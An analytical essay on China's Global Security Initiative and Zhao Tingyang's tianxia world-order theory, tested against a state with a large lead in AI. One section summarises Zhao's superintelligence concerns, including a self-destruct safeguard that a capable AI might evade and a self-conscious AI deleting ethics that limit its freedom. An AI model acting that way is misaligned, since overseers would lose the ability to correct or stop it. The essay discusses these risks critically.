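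Chinese officials describe the initiative very differently. *GSI gains fresh backing as risks grow* (Zhao, 2026), a China Daily report, quotes Wang Lixin, head of the Foreign Ministry's security cooperation department, as saying that it offers "partnership rather than alliance" and dialogue in place of confrontation. The report also cites Wang Fan, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, who argues that Chinese proposals would improve the existing order without overturning it. The white paper adds that China has never started a war, but Vietnam has reason to dispute this because Chinese troops invaded it in 1979.

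The reply is somewhat persuasive as a criticism of alliances, since they can make outsiders feel less safe and China has mostly avoided forming them. But it doesn't answer Matthews's point about the South China Sea, where the smaller claimants' problem is China itself. A Chinese promise to join no bloc does little to reassure them, because China can overpower any of them without allies.

### If one state jumps ahead in AI

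Suppose state A builds an AI system that finds flaws in government and military networks much faster than anyone could before. A says the system is for defence, and may be sincere. State B has the same flaws in its own networks, so it becomes less secure as soon as A can run the system.

B would first have to persuade A that its concern is legitimate, since no one else has the job of deciding. If A agreed, its obligation to B would depend on which sentence of the fourth commitment applied. One says that a country's security should not come at the expense of others. Read strictly, this would require A to give something up, perhaps by warning B of the flaws, admitting inspectors or leaving the system switched off. Under another, A need only "take into account" B's reasonable concerns, which a round of talks might satisfy. The GSI's general reliance on dialogue favours the weaker reading.

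Now suppose A is the United States and B is China, which is closer to the present situation. In the white paper published by Foreign Languages Press, China insists that neither country may deprive the other of its right to development "for the sake of maintaining its own lead", and condemns the abuse of export controls. An American lead would therefore be acceptable in itself, but an American ban on selling advanced chips to China to preserve that lead would not.

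The sentence about leads applies to China as well as the United States. Read literally, it would forbid an AI-dominant China from withholding chips or models from the United States just to stay ahead. But Beijing could defend such restrictions, because the white paper lists an improved export control system among China's own achievements and doesn't explain how to tell a proper control from an abusive one.

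B would be worse off than the GSI's equal wording suggests. A threatened state can normally look for allies, impose sanctions, try to catch up or negotiate, but the GSI discourages alliances and sanctions. If B asked China to slow down, Beijing could call the request an attack on its right to development, which the white paper treats as a red line and promises to defend with "resolute and strong counteraction". B could still build its own system, if it had the means, or keep negotiating.

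Any state with a large enough lead might behave this way, whatever its principles. China's nuclear policy offers a precedent for doing better. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, never to use them against states that have none, and to keep its arsenal at the minimum its security requires. Other governments have to take these promises partly on trust, but they know what would count as breaking them. The concept paper contains no such pledge for AI. If a Chinese government with a large lead in AI made one, for example by promising not to attack other countries' networks first, B would have better evidence that China accepted the principle as a limit on itself.

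## What is the tianxia system, and what does its author say about AI?

The tianxia system is Zhao Tingyang's proposal for a world institution that would stand above states and include every nation. China's official texts don't specify who would decide a dispute when talks fail, and Zhao thinks sovereign states can never fill that gap by themselves. Since at least 2018, he has also written about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and he considers its danger a strong reason to build the institution.

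Zhao is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body in Beijing. China Books Review (2025), in *all under heaven*, calls him the most eminent advocate of tianxia, but adds that the Chinese state cares less about the idea's substance than about using it to discredit the American-led order. Zhao published his first book on the subject in Chinese in 2005. In an interview, *Tianxia system for a future world and peace in the future* (Zhao, 2024), he called that book only an introduction and said that the complete theory came in his second, *All under Heaven*, in 2016. Only the last of the second book's three parts is about the future.

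### The world as a "non-world"

Zhao finds three meanings in the word tianxia: the land under the sky, the hearts of all peoples, and a political institution for the whole world. Only the land exists so far. A conqueror who took every country would still lack the other two, because people must give their support willingly. In *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven'* (Zhao, 2006), he calls the present world a "non-world" because it exists geographically but has no political existence of its own.

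Two years later, in *A Political Philosophy of World* (Zhao, 2008), he argued that the real problem is a failed world, rather than the failed states Americans often complain about, and that no country can always succeed in a failed world. He blamed Western theory for treating the state as the largest political unit, so that even its plans for world peace are plans for bargaining among states. Zhao prefers a rule from Laozi, the founder of Taoism, that one should view a village as a village, a state as a state and the world as the world.

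Zhao does not think the United Nations can be the missing institution. He calls it "an agora without a polis", meaning a Greek marketplace where citizens debate, without the city-state that could act on their debates. UN members bargain for national interests, and a superpower can ignore the result. Zhao grants that dialogue has reduced the number of wars, but he thinks it has not reduced conflict, because one government can understand another's position perfectly and still not accept it. This argument is a problem for the GSI, which relies almost entirely on dialogue.

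### Nothing left outside

Zhao wants the new system to rest on three "constitutional concepts", the most basic of which is the internalisation of the world. In economics, a negative externality is a harm that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke. Zhao argues that if every nation belonged to one system, no harm could fall outside it, so negative externalities between nations would disappear. He compares the arrangement to Noah's Ark.

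The argument is a little hasty. People can live near a factory under the same government for decades before any law makes the owner pay for the smoke. Belonging to one system makes such a law possible, but somebody still has to write and enforce it, so the result depends mostly on Zhao's other rules.

Tianxia would include everyone without making them alike. Zhao retells an old Chinese debate in which a minister tells his lord that harmony is like a soup of many ingredients, whereas agreement is like adding water to water. He now prefers to translate the Chinese word for harmony as "compatibility". Zhao also insists that tianxia is "not a community, but a common system", because a community needs shared beliefs and he does not expect the world to have any. That sets his proposal apart from the official "community with a shared future", whether or not he intended it to.

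He also rules out permanent enemies, so no people may count as essentially incompatible with the rest because of nationality or religion. One of his illustrations is the story of a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and did not mind, since another man of Jing would find it. Confucius thought the man should have left out Jing and said only that a man would find it, and Laozi would have left out "man" as well.

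### Hostility first, gain second

Zhao's rule for making choices is relational rationality, which puts reducing mutual hostility before increasing one's own gain. He contrasts it with the individual rationality of economics, in which each party does whatever benefits it most.

An invented example shows the difference. Two states are deciding whether to race ahead with a risky technology. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If each pursues its own gain, both will therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

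A state that follows Zhao's rule first considers how much its choice would hurt the other state. Racing lowers the other state's payoff by 3 if that state is holding back and by 4 if it is racing too. Holding back is less hostile in both cases, so two states that follow the rule both hold back and get 3 each.

Neither state can follow Zhao's rule by itself, because the rule requires hostility to fall on both sides, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The definition also has no unit for hostility, so a government can't use it to work out how much gain to give up for how much peace. Taken literally, it would rank even a tiny reduction in hostility above an enormous gain.

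### Confucian improvement in numbers

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one party gains and nobody loses. Zhao thinks this standard is too weak, because all of the benefit can go to one side. His own standard, Confucian improvement, requires that one party gains if and only if all the others gain. In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (Hanafi, 2024), an interview with the sociologist Sari Hanafi, he explained that if anyone gets a Pareto improvement, everyone must get one.

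Suppose two states start with 10 units of benefit each. The pairs below give the first state's benefit and then the second's.

| Move from (10, 10) to | Pareto improvement? | Confucian improvement? | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 9) | No | No | 21 |
| (30, 10) | Yes | No | 20 |
| (30, 11) | Yes | Yes | 19 |
| (14, 14) | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The move to (30, 10) fails Zhao's test because the second state gains nothing. A move to (30, 11) passes, even though the first state takes 20 of the 21 new units and the gap between the two grows from 0 to 19. The test requires only that every state gain something, so (30, 11) passes just as (14, 14) does.

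Confucian improvement is compatible with a very unequal world. If the first state supplied AI to the rest of the world, it could become far richer than its customers and still satisfy the test every year, provided each customer also became slightly better off. This would be easy for a country with a commanding lead in AI, because sharing a good model costs much less than building one.

It is much stricter about leaving anyone out. If a third state also starts at 10, a move to (30, 11, 10) fails because that state gains nothing. A supplier could not sell to its friends and refuse a rival unless the rival gained in some other way. This would rule out many export controls, American or Chinese. It would also rule out some harmless changes, such as a crop model that helped only tropical farmers, unless countries like Norway also benefited in some way.

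A second problem for customers is that Zhao's definition does not specify the starting point from which to measure gains. Suppose the state at 11 runs its hospitals on the supplier's system and lets its own capacity lapse, so that losing the system would now reduce it to 4. The supplier offers a new contract that would leave the customer at 6. Both sides gain compared with ending the service, so the contract meets the definition. But the customer was at 11 the year before and at 10 before it bought the system, and the contract fails against either figure. Relational rationality might exclude the threat to cut off service that made the contract possible, if such a threat counts as hostility.

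Zhao's 2008 essay describes a more demanding version, a "Confucian equilibrium", in which X does well if and only if Y does well and X loses if and only if Y loses. Helping Y is then X's best strategy for helping itself. A single outcome of (30, 11) is weak evidence of such an equilibrium. If the supplier could have taken its 30 anyway and added the extra unit as a gift, its gain didn't depend on the other party's, and it could take the gift back. A supplier paid only out of its customers' gains would come closer to the standard. In *Tianxia* (Zhao and Debray), an exchange with the French political philosopher Régis Debray, Zhao also wrote that the equilibrium requires institutional arrangements that let everyone improve at the same time, so the goodwill of the strongest party would not be enough.

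The result also depends on what the numbers measure. Everyone can gain income or health together, but when one state gains power over another, the other loses. Zhao has argued that power, status and prestige are worth having only because few people have them. If the second state counts its dependence as a loss of 2 units, the move to (30, 11) takes it to 9 and the test fails, so the supplier would prefer to leave that loss out.

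### The reversed Golden Rule and the imitation test

The traditional Golden Rule, in its negative form, forbids doing to others what you would not like them to do to you. Zhao objects that under this rule "I" still decide what is good for everyone. His version is "Never do to others what others would not like you to do to them", nearly the same wording he proposed in the 2006 essay.

The change would matter to an AI supplier. Under the traditional rule, a government whose citizens mostly accept facial recognition could sell the system abroad with a clear conscience, because it asks nothing of others that it would not accept itself. Under Zhao's rule, it would have to find out what the other country's people wanted. This would also help the customer in the earlier example, because a state that dislikes dependence could say so and the supplier would have to respect that.

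Read literally, the reversed rule gives everyone a veto, including an aggressor that doesn't want other countries to stop it and a laboratory that doesn't want inspectors to close it down. Zhao needs a world institution that can stop the aggressor and close the laboratory, so he must allow some exceptions, although the rule contains none.

In the 2008 essay, Zhao proposes another test, arguing that a strategy is bad if it backfires once everyone copies it. In the race described above, a state that races alone gets 5, but when the other side copies it, both get 1, so racing fails the test and holding back passes. Zhao's main target is politics that begins by identifying an enemy, which he associates with the German jurist Carl Schmitt. He argues that if every nation practised it, conflict would be permanent.

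The imitation test resembles Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, although Zhao's version looks at consequences. It is also a practical warning, because rivals usually do copy a successful strategy. An AI-dominant China might have less reason to fear imitation. If no other state could build comparable systems, none could copy what China did with them, and the score might stay at 5 and 0 for a long time. The strategy would still fail the test, but only on the assumption that others could imitate it, which a leader who cared only about results could ignore.

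### From self-driving cars to superintelligence

Zhao's first major essay on AI appeared in 2018. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI policy, devoted an issue of his newsletter to it. The issue's title, *The Bostrom of China?* (Ding), compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the risk from superintelligent AI widely known in English. Zhao's concern about this risk was unusual, since many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machines will ever surpass human intelligence, according to Noema magazine's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*.

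Zhao began with nearer problems. According to Ding, these were a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguished from the well-known trolley problem, as well as unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. He then treated superintelligence as a threat to human existence and proposed three conditions for safety:

1. **Abundant energy.** With a source such as extremely efficient solar power, people and machines would not have to compete for resources.
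2. **A built-in self-destruct device.** It would destroy an AI system that tried to modify its own programming.
3. **A tianxia system.** Zhao thought the problem needed a new kind of politics as well as engineering.

The energy condition would remove one cause of conflict, but it would not stop a machine that sought control for other reasons. Zhao has acknowledged that the second condition is weak. In his fuller account, any command to delete the device would set it off, an idea he borrowed loosely from the logician Kurt Gödel. He called this a philosophical fancy and accepted that a sufficiently capable AI might find a way around it. He also recognized that if people came to rely on an AI for survival, destroying it would be a disaster too. He concluded that the only sure method was to prohibit AI that can reflect on itself.

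That conclusion follows from his argument in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (Zhao, 2019) that the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness rather than capacity. A machine that could reflect on its own system would know how to remake it with new rules, especially if it invented a language as capable as a human one. It would be most dangerous if it also learned human desires, emotions and values, which Zhao thinks are the basis of all hostility.

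Much Western work on AI safety tries to give machines good values. Zhao objects that people disagree about values, so an AI that learned one set might despise people who hold another. A self-conscious AI might also delete any ethics that limited its freedom. He would rather AI had no preferences, and compares such a mind to a Buddha's.

Qin Zizhong, in a paper on the mind of AI and its limits, objects that Zhao defined human self-consciousness without showing how a machine would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. This is a serious problem for a proposed ban, because inspectors would need to know what to look for. Zhao also thought that AI at the time could only calculate within given rules and could not create new ones. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That is hard to dismiss as calculation, though it does not show that the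 systems are conscious.

By emphasizing consciousness, Zhao leaves out the threat from states that use AI. An AI that finds weaknesses in foreign networks can threaten other countries without being conscious, since the government using it supplies the motive. Zhao does consider some human misuse. He fears that a privileged class might use AI and gene editing to make itself superhuman, then deny everyone else the same improvements. His reasoning about a class applies easily to a state that kept the most capable AI for itself.

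His book *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) brought these arguments together. In a review, Xuejian Zhou explains that the myth is the arrival of a conscious super AI that upsets humanity's place as the thinking subject, and the elegy is for what people would lose. Zhao keeps the self-destruct device in the book and goes further on politics. According to Zhou, he holds that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks.

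### Why technology would need a world institution

Zhao begins his argument for that claim with the kind of race described earlier, which companies can fall into as well as states. He argues more generally that adding up rational individual choices does not produce a rational collective one. He thinks voting and markets have the same defect.

Zhao also argues that ethical criticism is too weak to stop capital, technology and political power once they work together. A national law would bind only one competitor, and the UN cannot restrain a superpower. He therefore wants a global constitution and a political system that can enforce it. Its most important uses would include limiting dangerous technologies worldwide.

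The first half of this argument is persuasive, and many people who have never heard of tianxia would accept it. The step from enforcement to a world institution above all states is weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has its own inspectors, although its members remain sovereign and a few countries have never joined. Governments could try something similar for AI.

Zhao's best answer would be that superintelligence makes exceptions more dangerous. A state outside the chemical weapons treaty can do terrible harm, but it does not endanger all of humanity. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could do so, one absent state would defeat the agreement. His insistence that nothing may lie outside the system is therefore more convincing for superintelligence than for trade or culture. But the institution would need the power to stop the leading AI developer. If that developer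 were an AI-dominant China, the institution might in practice have that power only with Beijing's consent.

Timing is also a problem. In the 2024 interview, Zhao said that the material conditions for a tianxia system include further development of AI, an efficient energy source such as nuclear fusion, a single world currency and a common tax rate. By his account, then, the world needs more advanced AI to build the system that would make advanced AI safe. A modest AI might be enough to help run the institution before a dangerous one arrives, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. But the institution could come too late, and Zhao says the conditions for it do not exist today.

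### Smart democracy

Zhao also proposes changing how countries make decisions. He believes that those who control money, media and political power have learned to manufacture public opinion, a condition he calls "publicracy", and that existing democracies cannot distinguish manufactured opinion from genuine opinion. His remedy, "smart democracy", has two stages.

In the first, each person casts one vote for something and one against, and the option with the largest net support wins. In an example Zhao gave Hanafi, A receives 51 percent in favour and 31 percent against, for a net score of 20, while B receives 41 percent in favour and 11 percent against, for a net score of 30. B wins, although A would have won an ordinary election. If the net scores are equal, the option with more positive votes wins. The system favours options that few people strongly dislike.

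In the second stage, a scientific committee approves or rejects what the people have chosen. Zhao presents this as a separation of powers, with the people deciding what is desirable and the experts deciding what is feasible. Under this description, the experts cannot choose a policy of their own, but no policy can pass without their approval. He estimates that the procedure is about 50 percent modern democracy, 30 percent the method of Jizi, an ancient Chinese adviser, and 20 percent Plato's philosopher king.

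Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts. Zhao admitted he had no perfect solution. He would rely on reputation, choosing leading scientists and winners of important prizes, and would cut off any secret financial links. He hoped the experts would be honest. This might work tolerably where universities and prize juries are independent. But if a government controls both, it would also control who gains a reputation, and the committee could become a second vote for the government.

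Feasibility is rarely a purely scientific matter either. Scientists can estimate what a new railway or a higher pension would cost, but whether a country can afford it depends on what its people are willing to give up, so an expert who rejects the pension is making a political choice. Zhao had shown some sympathy for experts making such choices long before he proposed a voting system. In the 2006 essay, he described the unspoken Chinese theory that most people do not know what is best for them but the elite do, and he added that the masses always seem to choose wrongly.

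Zhao hopes that AI will eventually help. He told Hanafi in 2023 that a super AI might serve as an "add-on to human minds", work with them and finally form a shared "trans-subjectivity" that was smarter and less ideological. This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 book. There, as Zhou summarises it, super AI means a self-conscious machine, which Zhao had wanted to prohibit. He may have had a safer kind of machine in mind in 2023, but an AI would seem to need to be a subject itself to share in trans-subjectivity.

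Smart democracy is mainly a proposal for reforming individual countries, and Zhao has not said that the world institution would vote in the same way. If it did, and AI helped its scientific committee judge what was feasible, the supplier of that AI could influence which of the world's choices the committee accepted. Zhao's proposal has no rule on whose models the experts should use.

He was no more confident in June 2026, when Fudan University (2026) published his recommendation of a colleague's book on superintelligence. He wrote that all response strategies have shortcomings and may not work, and he hoped that time would be "willing to wait for humanity".

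### Does any text name China as ruler?

None of these essays and interviews argues for a China-centred world order, and Zhao has rejected the idea several times. When his 2024 interviewer raised the fear that such a system would replace the American one, Zhao called it "completely unfounded". He said tianxia is "a political philosophy, not a political strategy", and that replacing one hegemon with another no longer suits the world. A review of another of his books in the Asian Review of Books also found that he does not argue for a new tianxia centred on China and does not expect one soon.

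In the exchange with Debray, Zhao wrote that tianxia would have no place for a king, because "the system itself is king". He compared it to Switzerland, where the centre coordinates the cantons and some citizens cannot name the president. He added that tianxia could not mean making Chinese values universal. Debray still asked who would nominate the judges of its supreme court.

Zhao is also cautious about holding up China as a model. When Hanafi asked him how China measured up to the tianxia ideal, he answered that tianxia is a concept for the whole world and that he was not sure China could count as a paradigm of it. He did call China a partial example, a "world-pattern state" that since the Han dynasty had governed different cultures under different systems and so reduced conflict among them. A Chinese official could quote that passage approvingly, but Zhao does not claim in it that China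 has a right to rule other countries.

The 2006 essay is less reassuring, because in it Zhao still describes tianxia as an ideal empire. It can be governed by any qualified candidate, from any nation, who best knows how to improve the happiness of all peoples. He points out that Mongol and Manchu rulers governed China itself for about 400 years and that the Chinese regarded their dynasties as legitimate. By the same logic, China or Brazil could govern the world. The candidate would need the support of the people, which Zhao would judge by observing social trends and whom people freely choose to follow, because he trusts elections less.

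Zhao writes in that essay that the one who governs "will not be a dictator or a superpower". Read strictly, this would rule out any state with an overwhelming lead in AI, including China, however well it behaved. He may only have meant that strength alone does not give a state the right to govern, in which case a superpower could still be eligible if it had the people's support. He does not say who would decide whether it had that support.

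## Is the tianxia system hegemony under another name?

The tianxia system is not hegemony as Zhao Tingyang describes it, because no country has a right to lead under his theory. But a very powerful state could probably run a tianxia system and claim to follow its rules, because Zhao offers few ways to stop a state from doing so.

### Callahan's reading

The best-known critic is William Callahan, a scholar of international relations. In a 2008 essay, he asked whether tianxia would end hegemony or start a new one, and concluded that it offered "a new hegemony where imperial China's hierarchical governance is updated" (quoted in Richard Rigby's *Tianxia*, 2013).

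Callahan reached this conclusion mainly from Zhao's own wording. Zhao treats order as the highest political good, above freedom, and disorder as the main evil. He doubts that ordinary people know what is good for them, so he thinks an elite must judge for them. Because his world system has no outside, it has to turn enemies into friends rather than leave them alone, which raises the question of who has to change. In imperial China, the centre considered itself civilised and expected outsiders to become more like it. Callahan therefore thinks that a system that included everyone would also rank them.

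The point about elites is well supported. Zhao was still defending it in November 2019, when philosophers met at the Free University of Berlin to discuss the German edition of his book. *Berlin debates* (Zhao, Feger and colleagues, 2020) is an abridged record of the meeting, and Zhao checked its Chinese translation. In it, he distinguishes what people want from what they need, and compares people to pupils who may not want to learn what a good teacher has to teach.

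The argument that tianxia implies a Chinese hierarchy is weaker than the argument that it implies a hierarchy. Ralph Weber of the University of Basel said in Berlin that Zhao's book never states that China should be the new centre, but that its whole design and Confucian vocabulary suggest it. Zhao's published reply to Weber does not address this, but he told another speaker that nobody could own tianxia and that its proposer could just as well have come from Liechtenstein or Brazil. Xu (2013), in *Is Zhao's Tianxia System Misunderstood?*, likewise argues that many critics misunderstand the theory.

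Hopwood-Phillips (2025) makes a harsher complaint in *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, an essay for China Books Review. He writes that Zhao rejects the charge of favouring a China-centred, authoritarian world but won't admit that such a world would be terrible. This is not quite fair, because in Berlin in 2019 Zhao called hierarchy a serious problem in Confucian ethics and said that he wanted to remove both hierarchy and the hegemony of a centre from the old theory. He may not have succeeded, since his proposal gives a committee of experts a veto, which is also a form of hierarchy.

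### Was the old order as Zhao describes it?

Zhao's historical model is the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the larger Shang kingdom about 3,000 years ago. In his account, the Zhou were too weak to hold so many peoples by force, so they built a network of largely self-governing states around a royal centre. This system ended in 221 BCE, when the state of Qin conquered the others and founded a centralised empire.

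Historians describe a less attractive network. Cho-yun Hsu, in the prologue to *Utopia and Utopianism in the Contemporary Chinese Context* (Wang, Leung and Zhang, 2020), calls it a feudal network of royal lineages, in which the king's descendants and kinsmen founded many of the member states. By 770 BCE the dynasty had lost its western capital, and some two dozen vassal states then fought for supremacy. Sun Xiangchen of Fudan University said in the Berlin debate that the good period lasted only 275 years and left too few records to reconstruct it. He considers tianxia an ideal that nobody ever achieved.

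Zhao replied that the political model lasted about 800 years because even the warring states wanted to take over the system rather than abolish it. He also said that the true history of the Zhou didn't matter much to his theory, since he had taken the concept from them but invented the theory himself. This is a reasonable defence of a philosophical proposal, but it means he can't use the Zhou as evidence that the proposal would work.

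The later tributary order, in which foreign rulers sent envoys with gifts to the Chinese emperor and received trade and recognition in return, is more damaging to Zhao's case because it is much better documented. Zhao says it has nothing to do with his theory because tianxia ended in 221 BCE, long before the Ming and Qing dynasties, and he blames the American historian John Fairbank for confusing the two. But He Xinhua (2004), in an essay on tianxia as a regional experience, argues that tianxia was itself a single hierarchical world order and the conceptual basis of the tributary system.

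Peter Zarrow (2025), a historian at the University of Connecticut, argues in a review of *All under Heaven* that Zhao is inconsistent because he declares tianxia finished and then describes later dynasties in its terms. Zhao's other writings support this criticism. In a 2008 essay in Chinese, he accepts that after the Qin and Han dynasties the idea lost its institutional substance and became mostly a moral symbol. Yet in his exchange with Debray, he models his theory on an admirable older China that he says lasted until 1368, nearly 1,600 years after the tianxia system ended.

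Zarrow also questions the claim that China recognised no outside. He points out that Koreans and Vietnamese hardly considered themselves insiders and worked hard to keep their physical and cultural borders. He also asks whether the Dzungars, a Central Asian people whom the Qing conquered in the 1750s, ever accepted that the emperor stood for all under heaven. He concludes that tianxia was historically an instrument of power that made empire seem legitimate and normal. He says some other writers use tianxia as a fig leaf for Chinese expansion, but that this charge "clearly does not apply to Zhao".

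Chinese historians have made similar objections. Li Xin (2021), reviewing a Taiwanese collection on China's great-power ambitions, summarises the argument of Ge Zhaoguang, a historian at Fudan. Ge finds that classical tianxia nearly always separated inside from outside and the civilised Chinese from barbarians, and ranked them unequally. He argues that China grew into a vast realm through military campaigns, not by attracting its neighbours with its virtue. Ge accepts that power decides a great deal in the modern Western-led order, but thinks it decided just as much in the tributary one. Xu Bo (2017), an editor at a Beijing magazine on world affairs, writes in a study of the tributary system that the court was prepared to use force against anyone who challenged it. He warns against exaggerating the system's value for Chinese foreign policy today.

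Defenders of the tributary order also have some good evidence. The American political scientist David Kang counted only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841, a far better record than Europe's, though he accepts that China fought often on its northern frontier. On this view, the smaller states accepted a lower rank because they gave up little, sending tribute but keeping their own governments and gaining trade. In *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025*, Tang Meng Kit (2025) adds that neighbours also respected China's moral and cultural authority, although he accepts that power often mattered more than virtue.

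I find Kang's count persuasive evidence that an unequal order can be fairly peaceful when the strongest state asks for little. It helps Zhao less, because he has promised to remove the inequality, and it does not show that the neighbours would choose such an order again. Ge recalls that when he lectured in Seoul in late 2012, a Korean journalist and two professors asked him whether a stronger China intended to restore the tributary system.

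### The strong state in Berlin

Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, raised the problem most relevant to an AI-dominant China. If one member were strong enough to dominate the others for a long time, it might rationally choose to keep them subordinate, especially if its ideology made the arrangement look fair and the weaker members gained a little by submitting. Zhao's standard of Confucian improvement, which requires that everyone gain if anyone does, would not rule this out.

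Zhao said in the debate that he completely agreed about the danger. He mentioned Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which imagines a universe of alien civilisations with no morality, and said that morality exists only in societies where everyone is weak. Fortunately, he added, all human beings are weak. But an AI-dominant state that no other could match would no longer be weak in the way his argument requires, so his theory is least reliable when smaller states would need it most.

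Zhao declined to promise that everyone would end up equally well off. He warned that complete equality could cause a "heat death" of civilisation, in which nothing has more value than anything else. Many egalitarians would agree that people need not be equal in everything. But someone can accept unequal incomes and still object to domination, so Zhao's reply does not answer Gosepath's main worry.

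Walter Pfannkuche of the University of Kassel questioned Zhao's game theory, arguing that self-interest can already produce cooperation because people who cheat lose the trust of others and miss out on later gains. His argument raises the question of what relational rationality, Zhao's rule that reducing hostility comes first, can do that ordinary prudence can't.

The two-state race described earlier shows why this is a good question. Suppose the race repeats every year with the same payoffs: each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 5. If one state cheats, the other races from then on. The cheat gets 5, then 1, then 1, or 7 over three years, while holding back would have earned it 9. If neither state knows when the race will end, patient self-interest is enough to keep both holding back.

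Now suppose that after the first win the loser can never catch up. The winner collects 5 every year and has 15 after three years, so self-interest no longer holds it back. Relational rationality would still require it to refrain. This seems to me the best answer to Pfannkuche, but Zhao gave a different one. He said that individual rationality might yield 1 + 1 = 2, 1 − 1 = 0 or 2 + 0 = 2, whereas good relations could make 1 + 1 = 3. His example was Chinese villagers who used to help each other build and harvest without keeping accounts. But villagers have to live beside each other for decades, so they are playing Pfannkuche's repeated game.

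Luise Müller of the Technical University of Dresden asked what would keep everyone cooperating, and whether a central authority would have to punish states that broke the rules. Zhao trusted neither political authority nor spontaneous cooperation, and thought altruism too rare to rely on. He hoped for a world constitution but admitted that he had no practical strategy.

Zhao suggested in Berlin that a new tianxia, like individual countries, could make decisions through smart democracy. In this version, the people choose, and two expert committees, one of scientists and one of scholars in the humanities, approve or veto their choices. He adapted it from an ancient scheme that gave one vote each to the ruler, the ministers and the people, and two to divination. If both divinations were unfavourable, a proposal failed even when all three human votes supported it. Zhao replaces the diviners with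 experts, who are supposed to be free of government and party control.

Zhao's view of human rights gives the institution even more discretion. Christian Neuhäuser of the Technical University of Dortmund asked which equal rights the system would guarantee. Zhao proposed "prepaid" rights, which everyone receives in full at birth. Anyone who violates another person's right forfeits the corresponding right. A thief might forfeit property, for instance, which is roughly how a fine works. But the rule becomes dangerous with rights such as free speech, because a government could accuse its critics of violating others' rights and then declare that they had forfeited their own. Independent courts would reduce that risk, but Zhao's answer did not mention them.

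### Leaving and objecting

Pfannkuche also argued that because a majority in a large society will ignore some groups, the society should let people move elsewhere and let regions keep different laws. In a world state, that would mean free movement within its borders. Zhao does not address this suggestion in his published reply, but other parts of his theory partly meet it. He would keep existing states and leave domestic affairs to them. He also admires the Zhou system because a minister who lost his position could move to another state and still be considered inside the system. Under Zhao's system, a person who disliked one country could presumably move to another that would accept them.

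A state could not leave the tianxia system. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member withdraw with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but Zhao wants a system with no outside, which rules out withdrawal. His best defence of this is again the danger of superintelligence, which could harm the countries that stayed as well as the one that left.

This is a good reason to forbid exit from a few rules, but not to bind every state permanently to an institution with many other tasks. In Berlin Zhao listed war, nuclear weapons, climate, energy, AI, genetic technology, the internet, global finance and human rights, among others. Almost any domestic quarrel involves the internet or human rights, so the promise to leave domestic affairs alone depends on who decides which questions are global. Robin Celikates, also of the Free University, similarly argued that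 what the common good requires is itself a political dispute, which the theory cannot settle in advance. Zhao answered that his three basic concepts are political and do not rest on any one culture's ethics. That may be true, but people can disagree just as strongly about political concepts.

Hopwood-Phillips offers a useful test from China's own history. During the Second World War, Japan promoted a "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere" in which Asian peoples would supposedly flourish under Japanese leadership. China refused to join. Zhao would surely say that Japan was a conqueror without the people's support, and he would be right. But a future state that made the same objection to the world institution would need a body to hear it. Under smart democracy people can vote against particular proposals, so they could lawfully oppose a policy, but the outline Zhao gave in Berlin contains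 no election, court or party through which they could remove those in charge.

### What would restrain the centre?

Zarrow complains that Zhao tells readers very little about what a tianxia system would look like. The most specific limit he gives on its ruler comes from the Zhou dynasty. In his 2008 essay in English, Zhao says the armies of the king and of each large, medium and small state were in the ratio 6:3:2:1. On those figures, the king led but could not ignore the other states, because two large ones together could match him and three could beat him.

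A modern version might cap the centre's share of the world's AI computing power. Zhao's Berlin outline has no such cap and relies instead on expert vetoes, the powers that states keep, and the support of the people's hearts, a concept he conceded nobody had clearly defined.

Under the Mandate of Heaven in Chinese tradition, a ruler who governs badly loses the right to rule, but this limits power only after the fact. Hsu writes that the Zhou took their victory over the Shang as proof that heaven had transferred its mandate to them, which he considers the earliest documented case of new rulers using such a claim as propaganda. If a successful rebellion is the proof that a ruler has lost the mandate, a ruler too strong to overthrow cannot be shown to have lost it.

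In Zhao's own account, the king of Qin at first meant to rebuild the tianxia system after conquering the other states in 221 BCE. His minister Li Si persuaded him not to, arguing that a centralised state would be smaller than all under heaven, but its ruler would control far more power and no vassals could start another round of wars. Zhao calls the argument irresistible. The first ruler in his account who was strong enough to choose between tianxia and direct control therefore chose direct control, and nothing in the system could prevent it.

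### Do officials use the word?

Hopwood-Phillips thinks the Chinese state values tianxia mainly for discrediting the American-led order. He also claims that Xi Jinping gave the idea his "seal of approval" as a guiding theory in the mid-2010s, but cites no speech or document in which Xi did so. His examples of official tianxia language are two classical phrases, "harmonizing myriad nations" and "all under heaven as one family", and a caption that uses the second phrase in a 2022 state television programme about Xi.

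The second phrase includes the word tianxia, but as the philosopher Roger Ames noted in Berlin, Chinese people use it every day to mean simply "the world". An official who calls all under heaven one family may mean no more than an English speaker who talks about the human family. People with very different politics have also used the word. Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Chinese republic, used the slogan "the world is for all". In the 1950s, Rigby recounts, the editor Chu Anping accused the Communist Party of turning China into a *dang tianxia*, a "party empire". The party branded him a rightist, and the term largely disappeared from public debate until scholars revived it.

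The constitution's phrase "community with a shared future" uses *renlei* ("mankind"), not tianxia. Tang nevertheless hears tianxia in Xi's speeches, especially in "civilisational dialogue" and "mutual learning". Diplomats from many countries use similar language, so these phrases are weak evidence for Tang's reading.

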